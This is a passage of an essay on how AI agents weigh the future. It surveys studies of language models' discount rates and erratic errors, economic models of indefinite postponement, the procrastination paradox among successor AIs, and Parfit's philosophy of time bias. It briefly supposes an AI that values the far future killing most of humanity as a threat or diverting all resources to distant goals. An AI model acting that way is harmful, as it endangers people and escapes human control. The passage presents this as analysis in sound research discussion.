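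They then fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to these weights. The hyperbola fitted the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely, and the exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, as scores on a general knowledge test rose, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The hyperbolic shape of the curve is not enough to show this, because the weights also depend on the discount parameter κ. At 60 months, the weight is 1/7 if κ is 0.1 per month and 1/61 if κ is 1 per month. A hyperbolic curve measured at one moment also does not show that the model would abandon its plans.

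The result also leaves out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) suggests that such inconsistency is common. Its experiments offered models a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, with the larger sum at around $25, $55 or $85. One would expect a model to wait more often when the premium for waiting is higher, and less often when the delay is longer. The fitted choices of most models did not follow this pattern, including those of several models that reason before they answer.

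In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard set of 27 questions about money and delay to estimate hyperbolic discount rates for language models. The rates were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If these rates are per day, as is normal, a sum of money loses half its value to a person when it is delayed by about 77 days, and to the models when it is delayed by more than 200. When asked to reason step by step, a model with 4 billion parameters became less patient and one with 8 billion became more patient.

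A model could choose the later reward without understanding the choice. In a further test with 960 prompts, models chose between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts gave a deadline of one to five years, by which only the $20,000 would have arrived. On these prompts, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from Alibaba, still chose the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward. When the prompt mentioned no deadline, the model had a stable preference whatever the order.

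Of the 30 models Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested, only leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, respected the deadline 95% to 100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. So a model can have a steady preference about time without being able to use a date in a plan.

These preferences are also easy to change. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared models' choices after prompts that stressed either the future or the present. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt stressed the future, but adapted only partly to the identity or location of the person they were choosing for. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed Qwen's preference by adding a fixed pattern to the activity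 in one of its layers. At the best setting, this multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but a stronger push degraded the model's writing. A discount rate measured with one prompt may therefore reflect the prompt, or the role it puts the model in, as much as any lasting goal.

### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

All these experiments put a single choice to a model, and a model that answers such questions sensibly may still be erratic over a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They divided a model's error into two parts:

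error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's typical answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely inconsistent. A model can improve and become less coherent at once. If its squared bias falls from 0.1 to 0.02 and its variance from 0.3 to 0.08, its total error falls from 0.4 to 0.1, but its incoherence rises from 0.75 to 0.8. (These numbers are invented.)

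Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both were about equally accurate.

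Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

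Averaging several attempts reduces this kind of incoherence. With o4-mini on science questions, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged. In the invented example, averaging eight attempts would cut the variance from 0.3 to about 0.04 and the incoherence from 0.75 to about 0.27. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again.

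Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AIs to cause accidents through erratic behaviour more often than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this only for tasks with a clear right answer, where training had not rewarded the wrong thing. When training has rewarded the wrong thing, they expect bias, or consistent error, to become the main source of error as models improve. They tested models from 2025. Newer models finish much longer tasks, so total error has fallen, but this doesn't show how much of the remaining error is bias. Their measure also doesn't show how far into the future a model cares about outcomes.

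### Impatience or poor foresight

Noise in an agent's forecasts can look exactly like a preference for the present. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) describe an agent that cares equally about all times but can only estimate the value of future events by imagining them. Its estimate for an event at distance t is right on average, but the variance of the noise grows in proportion to t. The agent uses Bayes' rule to combine this estimate with what it knows about the usual value of such events.

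The noisier the impression, the more the agent should rely on what is usual. Let μ be the usual value, u the event's true value, and α the variance of the noise at a distance of one step divided by the variance in value among such events. The agent's estimate is then, on average,

μ + D(t)·(u − μ), where D(t) = 1/(1 + αt).

If μ is zero, the estimate is simply D(t)·u. That is hyperbolic discounting, although the agent isn't impatient at all.

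Suppose α is 0.1 and the agent can have a reward of 6 now or one of 10 in ten steps. It estimates the 6 accurately, but its estimate of the 10 averages 10/(1 + 1) = 5, so it usually takes the 6. If both rewards were a hundred steps further off, its average estimates would be about 0.55 and 0.83, and it would usually prefer the 10. So it tends to switch from the 10 to the 6 as the rewards approach, as a hyperbolic discounter does. But it has no wish to bind its later self, because it expects that self to be better informed.

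Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting when the same choice took the form of foraging. Presumably the monkeys understood the foraging task better, rather than having become more patient.

Choices alone may not show whether a language model cares little about the future or predicts it badly. Questions about money state the sum and the date, which removes some of the uncertainty, but a model may still assign a low probability to the money arriving or keeping its value. It may also have learned to give answers that fit hyperbolic discounting from the human writing it was trained on, even if those answers don't reflect what it cares about or predicts.

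Gabaix and Laibson predict that the kind of agent they model will seem more patient when it has more experience, more intelligence or more time to think. The language-model results only partly fit this prediction, since step-by-step reasoning made the larger model in the 27-question test more patient and the smaller one less patient. The choices of more capable models fit a hyperbolic curve more closely, but this doesn't show whether the prediction holds, because the prediction is about how steep the curve is.

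A better test would be to improve the model's information about a later outcome and see whether its choices change. Discounting should shrink if it comes from poor forecasts and remain if it comes from a real lack of concern. Researchers could also use outcomes that are worse than usual. If such events are usually worth 1 and this one is worth 0.5, the forecaster with α = 0.1 will value it at about 0.75 from ten steps away, while an agent that really discounts the future will value it at less than 0.5.

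## Why an agent that values the long run may postpone everything

An agent that cares about the distant future may neglect the present as thoroughly as a short-horizon agent neglects the future. *Rationalists don’t care about the future*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, raised both problems. It mainly argued that an agent with exponential discounting would care little about settling the galaxy. Even settlers travelling at the speed of light reach new stars at a rate that grows only as a power of the elapsed time, while the discount weights shrink exponentially. In the post's model, the value of each year grows with the square of the elapsed time and the weights halve every ten years. About 97% of all value then falls within the first hundred years, which supports the post's conclusion. The post mistakenly gives that share to the first ten years, which hold only 3%.

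The author later added that caring about the future is a problem too, because the utility of the distant future "overwhelms any considerations about the present". An AI that ignored the future might never settle space, but it also wouldn't kill 90% of the people on Earth for posing a threat during a dangerous transition.

In 2011 a commenter took up this point and asked when an expected-utility maximiser with no time preference would stop investing and enjoy something. The commenter argued that if it is rational today to give money to people who hope to create a galactic civilisation, then it would be rational in that civilisation to give up all one's computing resources to overcome the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will be left. In another LessWrong discussion, *What has rationality done for you*, a commenter called XiXiDu described the same worry. In XiXiDu's example,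 a keen mountaineer puts off climbing until it is safer, then until technology has made it safer still, and then because there are hostile aliens to fight. Even if no problems seem to remain, the mountaineer should check for mistakes, since overlooking a problem would be worse than spending time looking for one.

One reply to the 2011 comment was that enjoyment would begin at some point not yet known, and that postponing it forever is obviously irrational, however infinities should be handled. That is true, but it gives the agent no rule for when to stop postponing, and an agent can reach an obviously bad result through steps that each look like an improvement.

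Another reply was that people can enjoy life and secure the future at once. Someone objected that the two compete if resources are limited and can serve either purpose. The first person agreed but saw little such competition in practice. That is fairly plausible for people, because giving up an evening with friends doesn't reliably produce an evening of useful research. It is less plausible for an AI, which can use the same chips and electricity for almost anything.

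XiXiDu's critics also argued that fun is a form of maintenance. People who never rest work badly, and one commenter compared giving up fun to refusing to make engine oil because the hydrocarbons could have been petrol. XiXiDu answered that being unhappy for a few decades would reduce a person's efficiency less than playing games and going to the cinema. The maintenance argument justifies only as much enjoyment as the work requires, and an AI that doesn't get tired may require none. (Others suggested bargaining between generations, or said that uncertainty about the future already limits how much it counts.)

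### A cake with no best way to eat it

Economists model this choice with the cake-eating problem, in which an agent has a fixed stock of something and decides how much to consume in each period. Mitra and Sorger (2014), in *Non-cooperative resource exploitation by patient players*, cite a 1967 paper by David Gale for the result that a single agent that does not discount the future has no best plan, because for any plan it chooses, another is better.

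Suppose the cake is one unit and eating an amount c in one period gives a utility of √c. If the agent divides the cake equally over N periods, its total utility is

N × √(1/N) = √N.

Eating everything at once gives a total of 1, spreading it over 100 periods gives 10, and spreading it over 10,000 periods gives 100. Doubling the number of periods raises the total by about 41%, because small portions are worth more per unit than large ones. As the number of periods N grows, the portion in each period shrinks towards zero, but an agent that eats nothing gets a total of 0, the worst possible result.

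Eating smaller and smaller amounts without ever finishing doesn't help either. A finite cake can't supply the same positive amount forever, so any plan that involves eating must have a larger portion in one period than in another. Moving a little cake from the larger portion to the smaller one makes the agent better off. The only plan with equal portions is to eat nothing, which is worse than every other plan.

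Discounting gives the problem a solution. Let β be the weight of the next period relative to this one, and let utility be the logarithm of the amount eaten, so that an extra crumb is worth 1/c to an agent already eating c. At the best plan, moving a crumb from one period to the next must make no difference, which means that each portion is β times the one before. If the first portion is c, the portions add up to

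c + βc + β²c + … = c/(1 − β).

This has to equal the whole cake, so the agent eats a share 1 − β of whatever is left in each period.

| β | Share of the remaining cake eaten each period | Periods until half is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | about 7 |
| 0.99 | 1% | about 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | about 693 |
| 1 | 0 | never |

For square-root utility, the formula in Mitra and Sorger gives a share of 1 − β², which is just under 2% when β is 0.99. For any β below 1, eating slowly is the best plan by the agent's own weights. In the last row, where β is 1, an agent following the rule eats nothing, which is the worst plan. A designer can therefore keep making the agent more patient and still get good plans, as long as β stays below 1.

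### Risk, rivals and running costs

An agent may care equally about all times and still act as if it discounted, because it might not survive. Khan and Stinchcombe (2014), in *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*, consider a society that will end at an unknown date T. The utility of period t counts only if society reaches that period, so the expected total is

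P(T ≥ 0)·u(0) + P(T ≥ 1)·u(1) + P(T ≥ 2)·u(2) + …

If the chance of destruction is 1% in every period, the chance of reaching period t is 0.99^t. An agent with logarithmic utility and no time preference then eats 1% of the remaining cake each period.

This protection disappears if the agent becomes safe quickly enough. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and halves every period. The chance of surviving forever is then about 98%, so no future period has a weight below 0.98. The agent with square-root utility can again make its expected total as large as it likes by spreading the cake over enough periods, and it has no best plan. A capable agent that removed the dangers to itself would lose its main reason to consume anything soon.

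Competition can have the same effect as risk. Mitra and Sorger prove that when two or more agents eat from the same cake, there can be an equilibrium without any discounting, provided that the utility of extra cake doesn't diminish too quickly. Under their formula, three agents with square-root utility each eat a quarter of the remaining cake in every period, which leaves a quarter for the next. If one of them saved a slice, the others would eat half of it in the next period. Each agent ends up with a total utility of 1. If they had divided the cake into thirds at the start and each had spread its share evenly over 300 periods, each would have had 10. Competition can therefore prevent endless postponement, but it is wasteful, and it doesn't help an agent that has no rivals.

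A milder way to prevent endless postponement is to assume that staying alive uses up resources. In *Proof for a Case Where Discounting Advances the Doomsday* (Koopmans, 1974), the economist Tjalling Koopmans supposed that a population needs a minimum amount of a resource at every moment and dies out when the resource is gone. A best plan then exists even without discounting. The population consumes the resource at a steady rate until nothing is left, and the best rate is the one that gives the most utility per unit of resource.

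Suppose an agent has one unit of a resource and needs 0.01 per period to keep running, and its utility each period is the square root of whatever it consumes above that. If it consumes only the minimum, it lasts 100 periods and gets no utility. If it consumes 0.04 per period, it lasts 25 periods and its total utility is about 4.3. The best rate is 0.02, which gives it 50 periods and a total of 5. If the agent discounted future utility, it would start at a higher rate, decline to 0.02 and run out sooner, as the paper's title suggests.

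The result depends on how much mere survival is worth. Koopmans set its value at zero and noted that some value must be chosen whenever a plan affects how long people live. If each period of bare existence were worth 0.1 in the example, the best rate would fall to about 0.0117, and the agent would last about 85 periods. About 70% of its utility would then come from merely existing, and the rest from what it consumed above the minimum.

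### Savings that grow

The cake stays the same size until the agent eats it, but many resources grow, which gives an agent another reason to leave them alone. Khan and Stinchcombe give the example of Vauban, Louis XIV's defence minister, who noted that a replanted forest starts to produce after almost 100 years and reaches full production after 200. He added up the costs and benefits without discounting and concluded that only the government and the church could take on such a project.

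Waiting for a forest to grow is worthwhile only for a finite time, because forests stop growing. Khan and Stinchcombe show that the same is true of a fishery, where a very patient manager can do nearly as well as possible by letting the stock recover for a finite time and then taking a steady catch forever. Suppose that a stock s left in the water becomes 2s − s² by the next period. The largest catch that can continue indefinitely is then 0.25, taken from a stock of 0.75. If the stock starts at 0.1 and the manager catches nothing, it rises to 0.19, 0.34, 0.57 and 0.81. After four periods of waiting, the manager can therefore start catching 0.25 each period and continue indefinitely.

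Money at compound interest has no such natural limit. The economist Potužák considers a saver who has an infinite horizon and doesn't discount the future. Each unit saved today grows into an enormous sum in the distant future, so saving looks better than spending unless an extra unit is infinitely valuable today or worthless in the distant future. If the saver can never have so much that more would be worthless, they have to cut present consumption to almost nothing, or to subsistence if they need a minimum, and postpone spending the rest forever.

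*Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell, 2005) explains a related problem that Koopmans found for growing populations. A planner can save for a splurge, a period when people consume more than the economy can sustain. If the population doubles every 35 years and the planner keeps capital per person constant, delaying the splurge by 35 years gives the same pleasure to twice as many people. The planner should therefore delay it, and the same reasoning applies again when the new date arrives. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

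The paradox arises only if the planner counts each person equally, so that larger generations have more weight. If every period has the same weight, a best path exists without discounting. Koopmans compared paths with infinite total utility by summing the differences between each period's utility and the highest level the economy could sustain forever. On the best path, an economy that starts poor gradually raises its consumption to the level that provides this utility. Koopmans concluded that, in this version of the model, zero was the smallest discount rate for which an optimal path exists. Giving each person in a growing population equal weight amounts to a discount rate below zero. An AI that makes more and more copies of itself and counts each copy's welfare would be in the same position as a planner who counts each person equally.

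Shiell's solution excludes any path on which consumption per person ever falls. A splurge has to end in a fall, so the planner no longer has any reason to save for one. The drawback is that the planner must sometimes reject a path that gives some people more and nobody less.

Economists often argue that without discounting, we would have to invest nearly all our resources for future people and could never use them, because reinvesting would always do more good. Rendall summarises this argument in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*. Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, argues that utilitarians who don't discount could never get trapped into postponing forever, whether they followed their principle successfully or only tried to. On this view, the real difficulty is that people who can't foresee the end of the world can't work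 out how much to save. Discounting is a defensible answer only together with a rule against risking catastrophe.

Rendall is right about any agent that compares whole plans, because never consuming anything is one of the worst plans. But an agent that asks only whether to wait one more day can still wait forever. In *The Doubling Box*, another LessWrong post, an immortal agent has a sealed box of tokens that it can exchange for utility. The number of tokens doubles every day until the agent opens the box. Whenever it opens the box, it would have done twice as well by waiting another day, but if it never opens the box, it gets nothing. This agent can fail even with fixed weights, because it treats the value of waiting as something it already has, whereas the agent with a moving window failed to take the growing prize because its weights kept moving.

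Ordinary discounting doesn't solve the problem of the box. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, tomorrow's tokens are still worth 1.8 times today's, and a 1% daily risk of destruction makes almost no difference. The weights have to fall by more than half each day before the agent will open the box. One alternative is to decide by chance. If the box starts with one token and the agent tosses a coin every day, opening the box on heads, it will almost certainly open it eventually, and the expected number of tokens is

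1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/8 + …

which is infinite. But half the time it gets one token, and seven times out of eight it gets four or fewer. Starting the coin tosses a day later would double every possible result, so this isn't a best plan either.

A limit on utility makes the box much easier to deal with. Suppose its value is 5 on day 1, 7.5 on day 2 and 8.75 on day 3, halving the distance to 10 each day. Without discounting or risk, there is still no best day to open it, as with the growing prize, but an agent that opens it on day 10 loses less than 0.01 compared with any later day. With a 1% daily risk of destruction, the best day is day 6, when the box is worth about 9.84.

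### A button that each agent leaves to the next

An agent may also postpone something forever even when it gains nothing by waiting. In the procrastination paradox, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2013, an AI's goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button itself or leave the job to a successor with the same goal. It reasons that the successor will press the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Since the successor's proofs are reliable, the button will be pressed either way, and the AI concludes that it doesn't need to press it now. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

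Unlike the cake problem, this one has a good solution, which is to press the button at once. The agent fails to do so because its beliefs are wrong, not its values. The paradox came out of research on how an AI could trust successors that reason as it does. An AI that couldn't rely on its successors' proofs would have to check all their work, including work beyond its own abilities. But a chain of agents that trust one another without restriction will prove that one of them presses the button, even though none does.

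The usual diagnosis is that the argument lacks a base case. Each agent's confidence depends on the next agent's, and the chain never reaches an agent that will press the button regardless of what others do. If the chain of successors is well-founded, meaning that it can't go on forever, the last agent has nobody to hand over to and presses the button. A finite universe would ensure this. So would a counter that the first agent sets to, say, 100 and that every successor must lower by one before handing over, because an agent that receives a zero has to press the button. But the counter only limits the delay to 100 steps. With a 1% risk of destruction at each handover, the chance of getting through all 100 would be about 37%.

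Researchers have reproduced the paradox without proofs, using a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. (It avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases.) Let A(i) mean that agent i presses the button, and let B(i) mean that agent i or some later agent does. The rules are:

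- B(i) is true if A(i) or B(i + 1) is true.
- Agent i must press the button if the probability of B(i + 1) is below 1, and may do as it likes otherwise.

Suppose the oracle gave some B(i) a probability below 1. B(i + 1) can't be more likely than B(i), so its probability would also be below 1. Agent i would then have to press the button, which would make B(i) certain and contradict the supposition. The oracle must therefore assign a probability of 1 to every B(i). No agent is then obliged to do anything, and the oracle can consistently predict that no agent will press the button even though someone certainly will. It could also consistently predict that every agent will press it. The rules permit both because each prediction rests only on another prediction about a later time.

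A person can see at once that the button needs pressing now, and a system that can't reach so simple a conclusion may make other mistakes about the future. The problem may therefore matter, though some readers doubt it because real agents never face an infinite chain of successors. One proposed fix is to require that actions far enough in the future make very little difference to utility. An agent with even slight discounting would prefer to press the button now. But the requirement also implies that, for some length of time, a good civilisation that lasted that long and then died would be almost as good as one that never ended. Many people who care about the long run would reject this.

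### Waiting for a colder universe

Physics might give an agent a real reason to wait. In 2017 Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed the aestivation hypothesis to explain why we see no alien civilisations. It is named after the way some animals lie dormant through a hot summer. Perhaps alien civilisations exist but are inactive, saving their resources until the universe is colder.

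The argument starts from Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. The cosmic background radiation is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so one joule of energy is enough for at most about 4 × 10²² erasures. The background cools as the universe expands, and after more than a trillion years it will approach a minimum temperature about 10³⁰ times lower than today's. The same joule would then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. An agent that wanted to do as much computing as possible, and didn't mind when, would seem to have an overwhelming reason to wait.

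This wait would be finite, since the background eventually stops getting colder. But if it lasts 1.4 trillion years and the agent values computation in proportion to its amount, even a constant risk of destruction of about one in 20 billion per year would cancel the whole gain.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the gain doesn't exist. The hypothesis assumes that a computer has to dump its waste entropy into the background radiation. But today's universe contains enormous systems that are far from their maximum entropy, and a computer can transfer its waste to them. One bit of this spare capacity is enough to erase one bit of error at any temperature, so a civilisation can erase its errors just as well now as later.

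If Bennett, Hanson and Riedel are right, the universe is more like the original cake, a stock that doesn't grow while the agent waits. Parts of it even shrink, because stars burn fuel whether or not anyone uses their light. An agent that wants as much computing as possible should therefore start collecting resources early. When it should use them also depends on how it values extra computing. If ten times as much computing in one period is worth ten times as much to the agent, it can use the stock whenever it likes. If extra computing in the same period is worth less and less, it will still want to spread the stock thinly over time.

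### When the present loses out

An undiscounted sum over a million years gives this year the same weight as any other. This year is only a millionth of the total, but the agent won't neglect it for that reason alone. Suppose the agent can make this year worth 1 or 0, with no effect on later years. It will choose 1 whether ten years follow or ten million, because the later years add the same amount to both options. The worry that near-term states would barely affect an agent's choices is therefore mistaken when the options differ only in the near term.

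An agent that values the long run has reason to postpone consumption when giving up one unit now brings more than one unit later. How much it postpones depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption declines within a period. Suppose one unit of a resource would grow to ten by the second of two periods. An agent whose utility is proportional to consumption saves all of it. An agent with square-root utility consumes one eleventh now, because the first small amount consumed in a period adds so much utility. Growing savings and falling computation prices both give an agent reason to wait, but only until the growth or the price decline ends.

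Reducing risk can bring a far larger return. If the agent expects a million good years worth 1 each, reducing the chance of losing them by one in a million is worth as much as a year of enjoyment. If it expects ten billion years, a reduction of one in ten billion is enough. XiXiDu's complaint that there is always another problem to fix is accurate as long as such reductions remain available. An agent might spend its first thousand years on nothing else and still have 999,000 good ones to come. This is an excellent result by the undiscounted sum, though the selves who lived through the first thousand years may still have grounds for complaint.

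Even when waiting brings no gain, an agent may neglect the present because its utility function gives the present no weight. An agent that values only the final state of the universe treats every earlier state purely as a means. An agent that maximises its average utility over an infinite future does nearly the same. Khan and Stinchcombe define patient preferences as those that are indifferent between two histories whenever the histories differ in only finitely many periods. An agent with such preferences is indifferent to a billion empty years, provided that the years after them are as good as they would otherwise have been.

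Khan and Stinchcombe show how such an agent would treat an irreversible innovation that might turn out well or badly. If research will eventually reveal which, the agent should continue until it is practically certain, even though each period of research lowers utility, because no finite delay matters by its standards. An agent that added up utility over all periods would count each of these losses, and could decide that it had done enough research.

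## Whether an agent has reason to care about its nearer selves

An agent that postpones everything still looks after its present self to some extent, because it has to survive and keep working to reach the future it wants. It may guard the next few moments more carefully than any later ones, since everything later depends on them, but it cares about them only as a means. Suppose an agent must spend a year on repairs, and can do them in a painful way or in a pleasant way that uses slightly more resources, with the same results. If it values its present states only for what they lead to, it will choose the painful way to save resources, but if it values those states for their own sake, it may choose the pleasant one.

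Philosophers have mostly asked this question about people and their pleasures and pains, but their arguments apply to any agent that lasts through time and whose states can be good or bad for it.

### Equal concern for every time

The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a rational person cares as much about feelings a year from now as about feelings in the next minute, if both are equally certain. Philosophers call this temporal neutrality. It allows an agent to give less weight to a distant event because it may never happen, but uncertainty explains only part of people's impatience. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) considers someone who would rather have one block of chocolate today than two in a week. If every block is worth the same to this person and their only worry is dying first, they must think they have a 50% chance of dying within the week.

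Temporal neutrality gives every year equal weight, so an agent that values only the final state of the universe violates it, as does an agent with a short horizon. Neutrality still allows an agent to endure a thousand years of hardship to secure a million good ones, because equal weight doesn't rule out trade-offs between years.

The usual argument for neutrality is that timing is arbitrary. As Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, sets it out, a rational agent's preferences ignore arbitrary differences, a difference is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another, and the date of a pain is a difference of this kind. (People who prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla are safe, because they have a reason to choose the taste they enjoy more.)

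The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain next Wednesday, even though he knows he will mind the agony when it comes. Parfit thought the man was drawing an arbitrary line, because he cares less about a pain purely because of when it occurs. The edge of a horizon is also such a line. For example, an agent with a flat ten-day window cares fully about a pain on the tenth day but not at all about the same pain on the eleventh.

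Podgorski adds the case of Garfield, who minds pain on a Monday more than pain on any other day, whether that Monday is past, present or future. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than with anaesthetic next Monday. The man who ignores future Tuesdays starts to care when Tuesday arrives, so his weights change and he abandons his plans, as a moving-window agent does. Garfield always gives a particular day the same weight, so by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem he is time-consistent, like an agent with a fixed deadline.

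So if Garfield is irrational, it isn't because he is incoherent. A follower of Hume, who thinks there are no reasons for basic preferences, can criticise the first man for undoing his own plans but can't criticise Garfield for that. Podgorski suggests that the whole case against time bias may depend on whether there is a good argument against preferences like Garfield's, and finds serious weaknesses in most arguments on both sides.

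### Ten hours yesterday or one hour today

Temporal neutrality should also cover the past, but few people accept neutrality between past and future. In *Rationality and Time* (1984), Parfit imagines waking up in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. He would be relieved to learn that the surgery was yesterday, and so would most people, even though his life would then contain nine more hours of pain.

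Many philosophers see nothing wrong with feeling relieved that a pain is over, yet think it irrational to prefer a pleasure merely because it is nearer. In *Against Time Bias* (2015), Greene and Sullivan argue that anyone who rejects this bias towards the near should be completely neutral about when pleasures and pains occur.

One defence of the combination is that people can't affect the past, so they have no use for concern about it. Parfit answers that prisoners who can't prevent their torture still dread it, and are greatly relieved when it is over. Another defence is that time really passes and leaves past pain behind. Parfit responds by imagining an exile who learns that his dying mother faces months of suffering. A day later he learns that the suffering has already happened and she is dead, and he is hardly less distressed. Parfit finds it hard to believe that this distress is a mistake,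 as it would be if past pain didn't matter.

Neutrality about time seems least plausible when applied to the present. Pain matters because of how it feels at the time, so it seems absurd to call people irrational for minding agony more while they are in it. Parfit notes that if future pains stayed in the future forever, they wouldn't matter at all. The same must be true of pleasures, which is a reason to value present states for their own sake. An agent that treats every present moment as preparation never reaches the good moments that would justify it.

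Parfit suggests that a defender of neutrality could accept that people mind present agony more than future agony, and still hold that they shouldn't end it now if doing so would bring greater agony later.

### Present aims and one's own interests

Many people hold the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for themselves over their whole life. This theory requires neutrality between times but not between persons. Parfit tests it with an imaginary man called Proximus, who often puts off a pain even though he knows that the delay will make it much worse. Proximus knows the facts, thinks clearly and doesn't regret his attitude. A self-interest theorist can object that a pain is no less painful for being further away, but a pain is also no less painful for being someone else's. Proximus can ask why he may not consider when he feels a pain if the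 theorist may consider who feels it.

Someone who sides with Proximus may owe more to strangers. Sung (2023) argues in *Time Bias and Altruism* that people who discount the future ought to care more about others' present well-being than about their own well-being beyond some point in the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you give a stranger's present pain a tenth of the weight of your own, and that your concern for your own future halves every ten years. Your own pain then counts for less than the stranger's present pain if it is more than about 33 years away.

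In the second part of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues that the self-interest theory can be attacked from both morality and the present-aim theory. Morality asks for some impartiality between people as well as between times. The present-aim theory requires neither, because it holds that an agent has most reason to do what best serves its present aims. This theory has several versions. According to *Parfit's P*, Parfit thought the best was the critical version, which allows that some aims are irrational in themselves. On the simplest version, the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays is right on Monday to accept agony on Tuesday. On the critical version, his indifference can be irrational even though equal concern for all times isn't required.

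On the simplest view, an agent has reason to care about its next self only if its present aims give it one. An agent that values only the distant future has most reason to sacrifice its nearer selves, and an agent with a one-step horizon has most reason to sacrifice its later ones. This is close to ordinary decision theory, which takes an agent's utility function as given and evaluates choices by how well they serve it.

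### Concern that follows connection

Parfit's *Personal Identity and Rationality* (1982) gives a reason, other than timing itself, to care less about some future selves than others. Parfit holds that a person's identity over time consists only in connections such as memories, intentions and character, together with the body that supports them, and that no further fact makes a future person you. These connections come in degrees, and are usually fewer and weaker over longer periods. He adds the premise that it is not irrational to give a relation less weight where it is weaker, so you may rationally care less about a future self to whom you are less connected.

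How much reason you have now to care about a later self depends on how closely your present self is connected to it. The obvious objection is that all of your future is equally yours. Parfit compares this to saying that all your relatives are equally your relatives. In one sense that is true even of the birds outside the window, since they share distant ancestors with you. But you aren't obliged to leave them as much money as your children, because your children are more closely related to you.

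Parfit's argument gives people little reason to favor their nearest selves over slightly later ones. You are not much more closely connected to yourself in five minutes than to yourself in five days, and perhaps no more closely than to yourself in five years, though certainly more than to yourself in fifty. For people, the argument supports some neglect of old age, but not caring only about the next day. An agent that changed as much in an hour as a person does in fifty years could use the same argument to discount its future very steeply. The argument permits discounting but does not require it, so someone who thinks that an actual life always has enough connection may still care equally about all of it.

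There is evidence that people do discount in roughly this way. In *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, Bartels and Rips asked people to rate how connected two parts of their lives were. The stronger the connection, the less they discounted money and other benefits, such as good days at work, over the time between those parts.

Ahmed objects that different connections fade at different rates. The memory of scratching your nose lasts minutes, while a character trait may last decades. Suppose half of an agent's connections are permanent and each of the others has an even chance of lapsing every day. Tomorrow's self then keeps 75% of the connections, so a one-day delay starting now reduces the agent's concern by 25%. A one-day delay starting ten days from now reduces it by only about 0.05%. The agent's discount curve is therefore shaped like a hyperbolic one, and an agent that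 applies it afresh every day will reverse its plans. In Ahmed's example, a woman due to have 60 units of well-being on both Wednesday and Thursday accepts two trades that leave her with 50 on each day.

Pettigrew agrees that people who discount in this way are often exploitable but denies that this makes them irrational. It is irrational to choose an option that is certain to be worse than another, but having preferences that would lead to such a choice in some special situation is not the same as making it, and the situation may never arise.

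If Parfit is right, someone who accepts great pain in old age for a small pleasure now may be rational. Parfit still thinks this choice deserves criticism, and suggests that it may be morally wrong because its effects are worse overall. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, also treats prudence as a matter of moral requirements, which we owe to our present selves as well as our future ones.

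Such requirements could protect nearer selves better than temporal neutrality does. Many people think it wrong to make one person suffer so that another can gain slightly more than the first loses. A visit to the dentist seems different, because the same person bears the pain and gets the healthy teeth. But if the later self is barely connected to the earlier one, the visit looks more like hurting one person to benefit another. An agent that expects to change beyond recognition can't justify a thousand years of hardship just by saying that it will enjoy the reward.

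### A new agent at every moment

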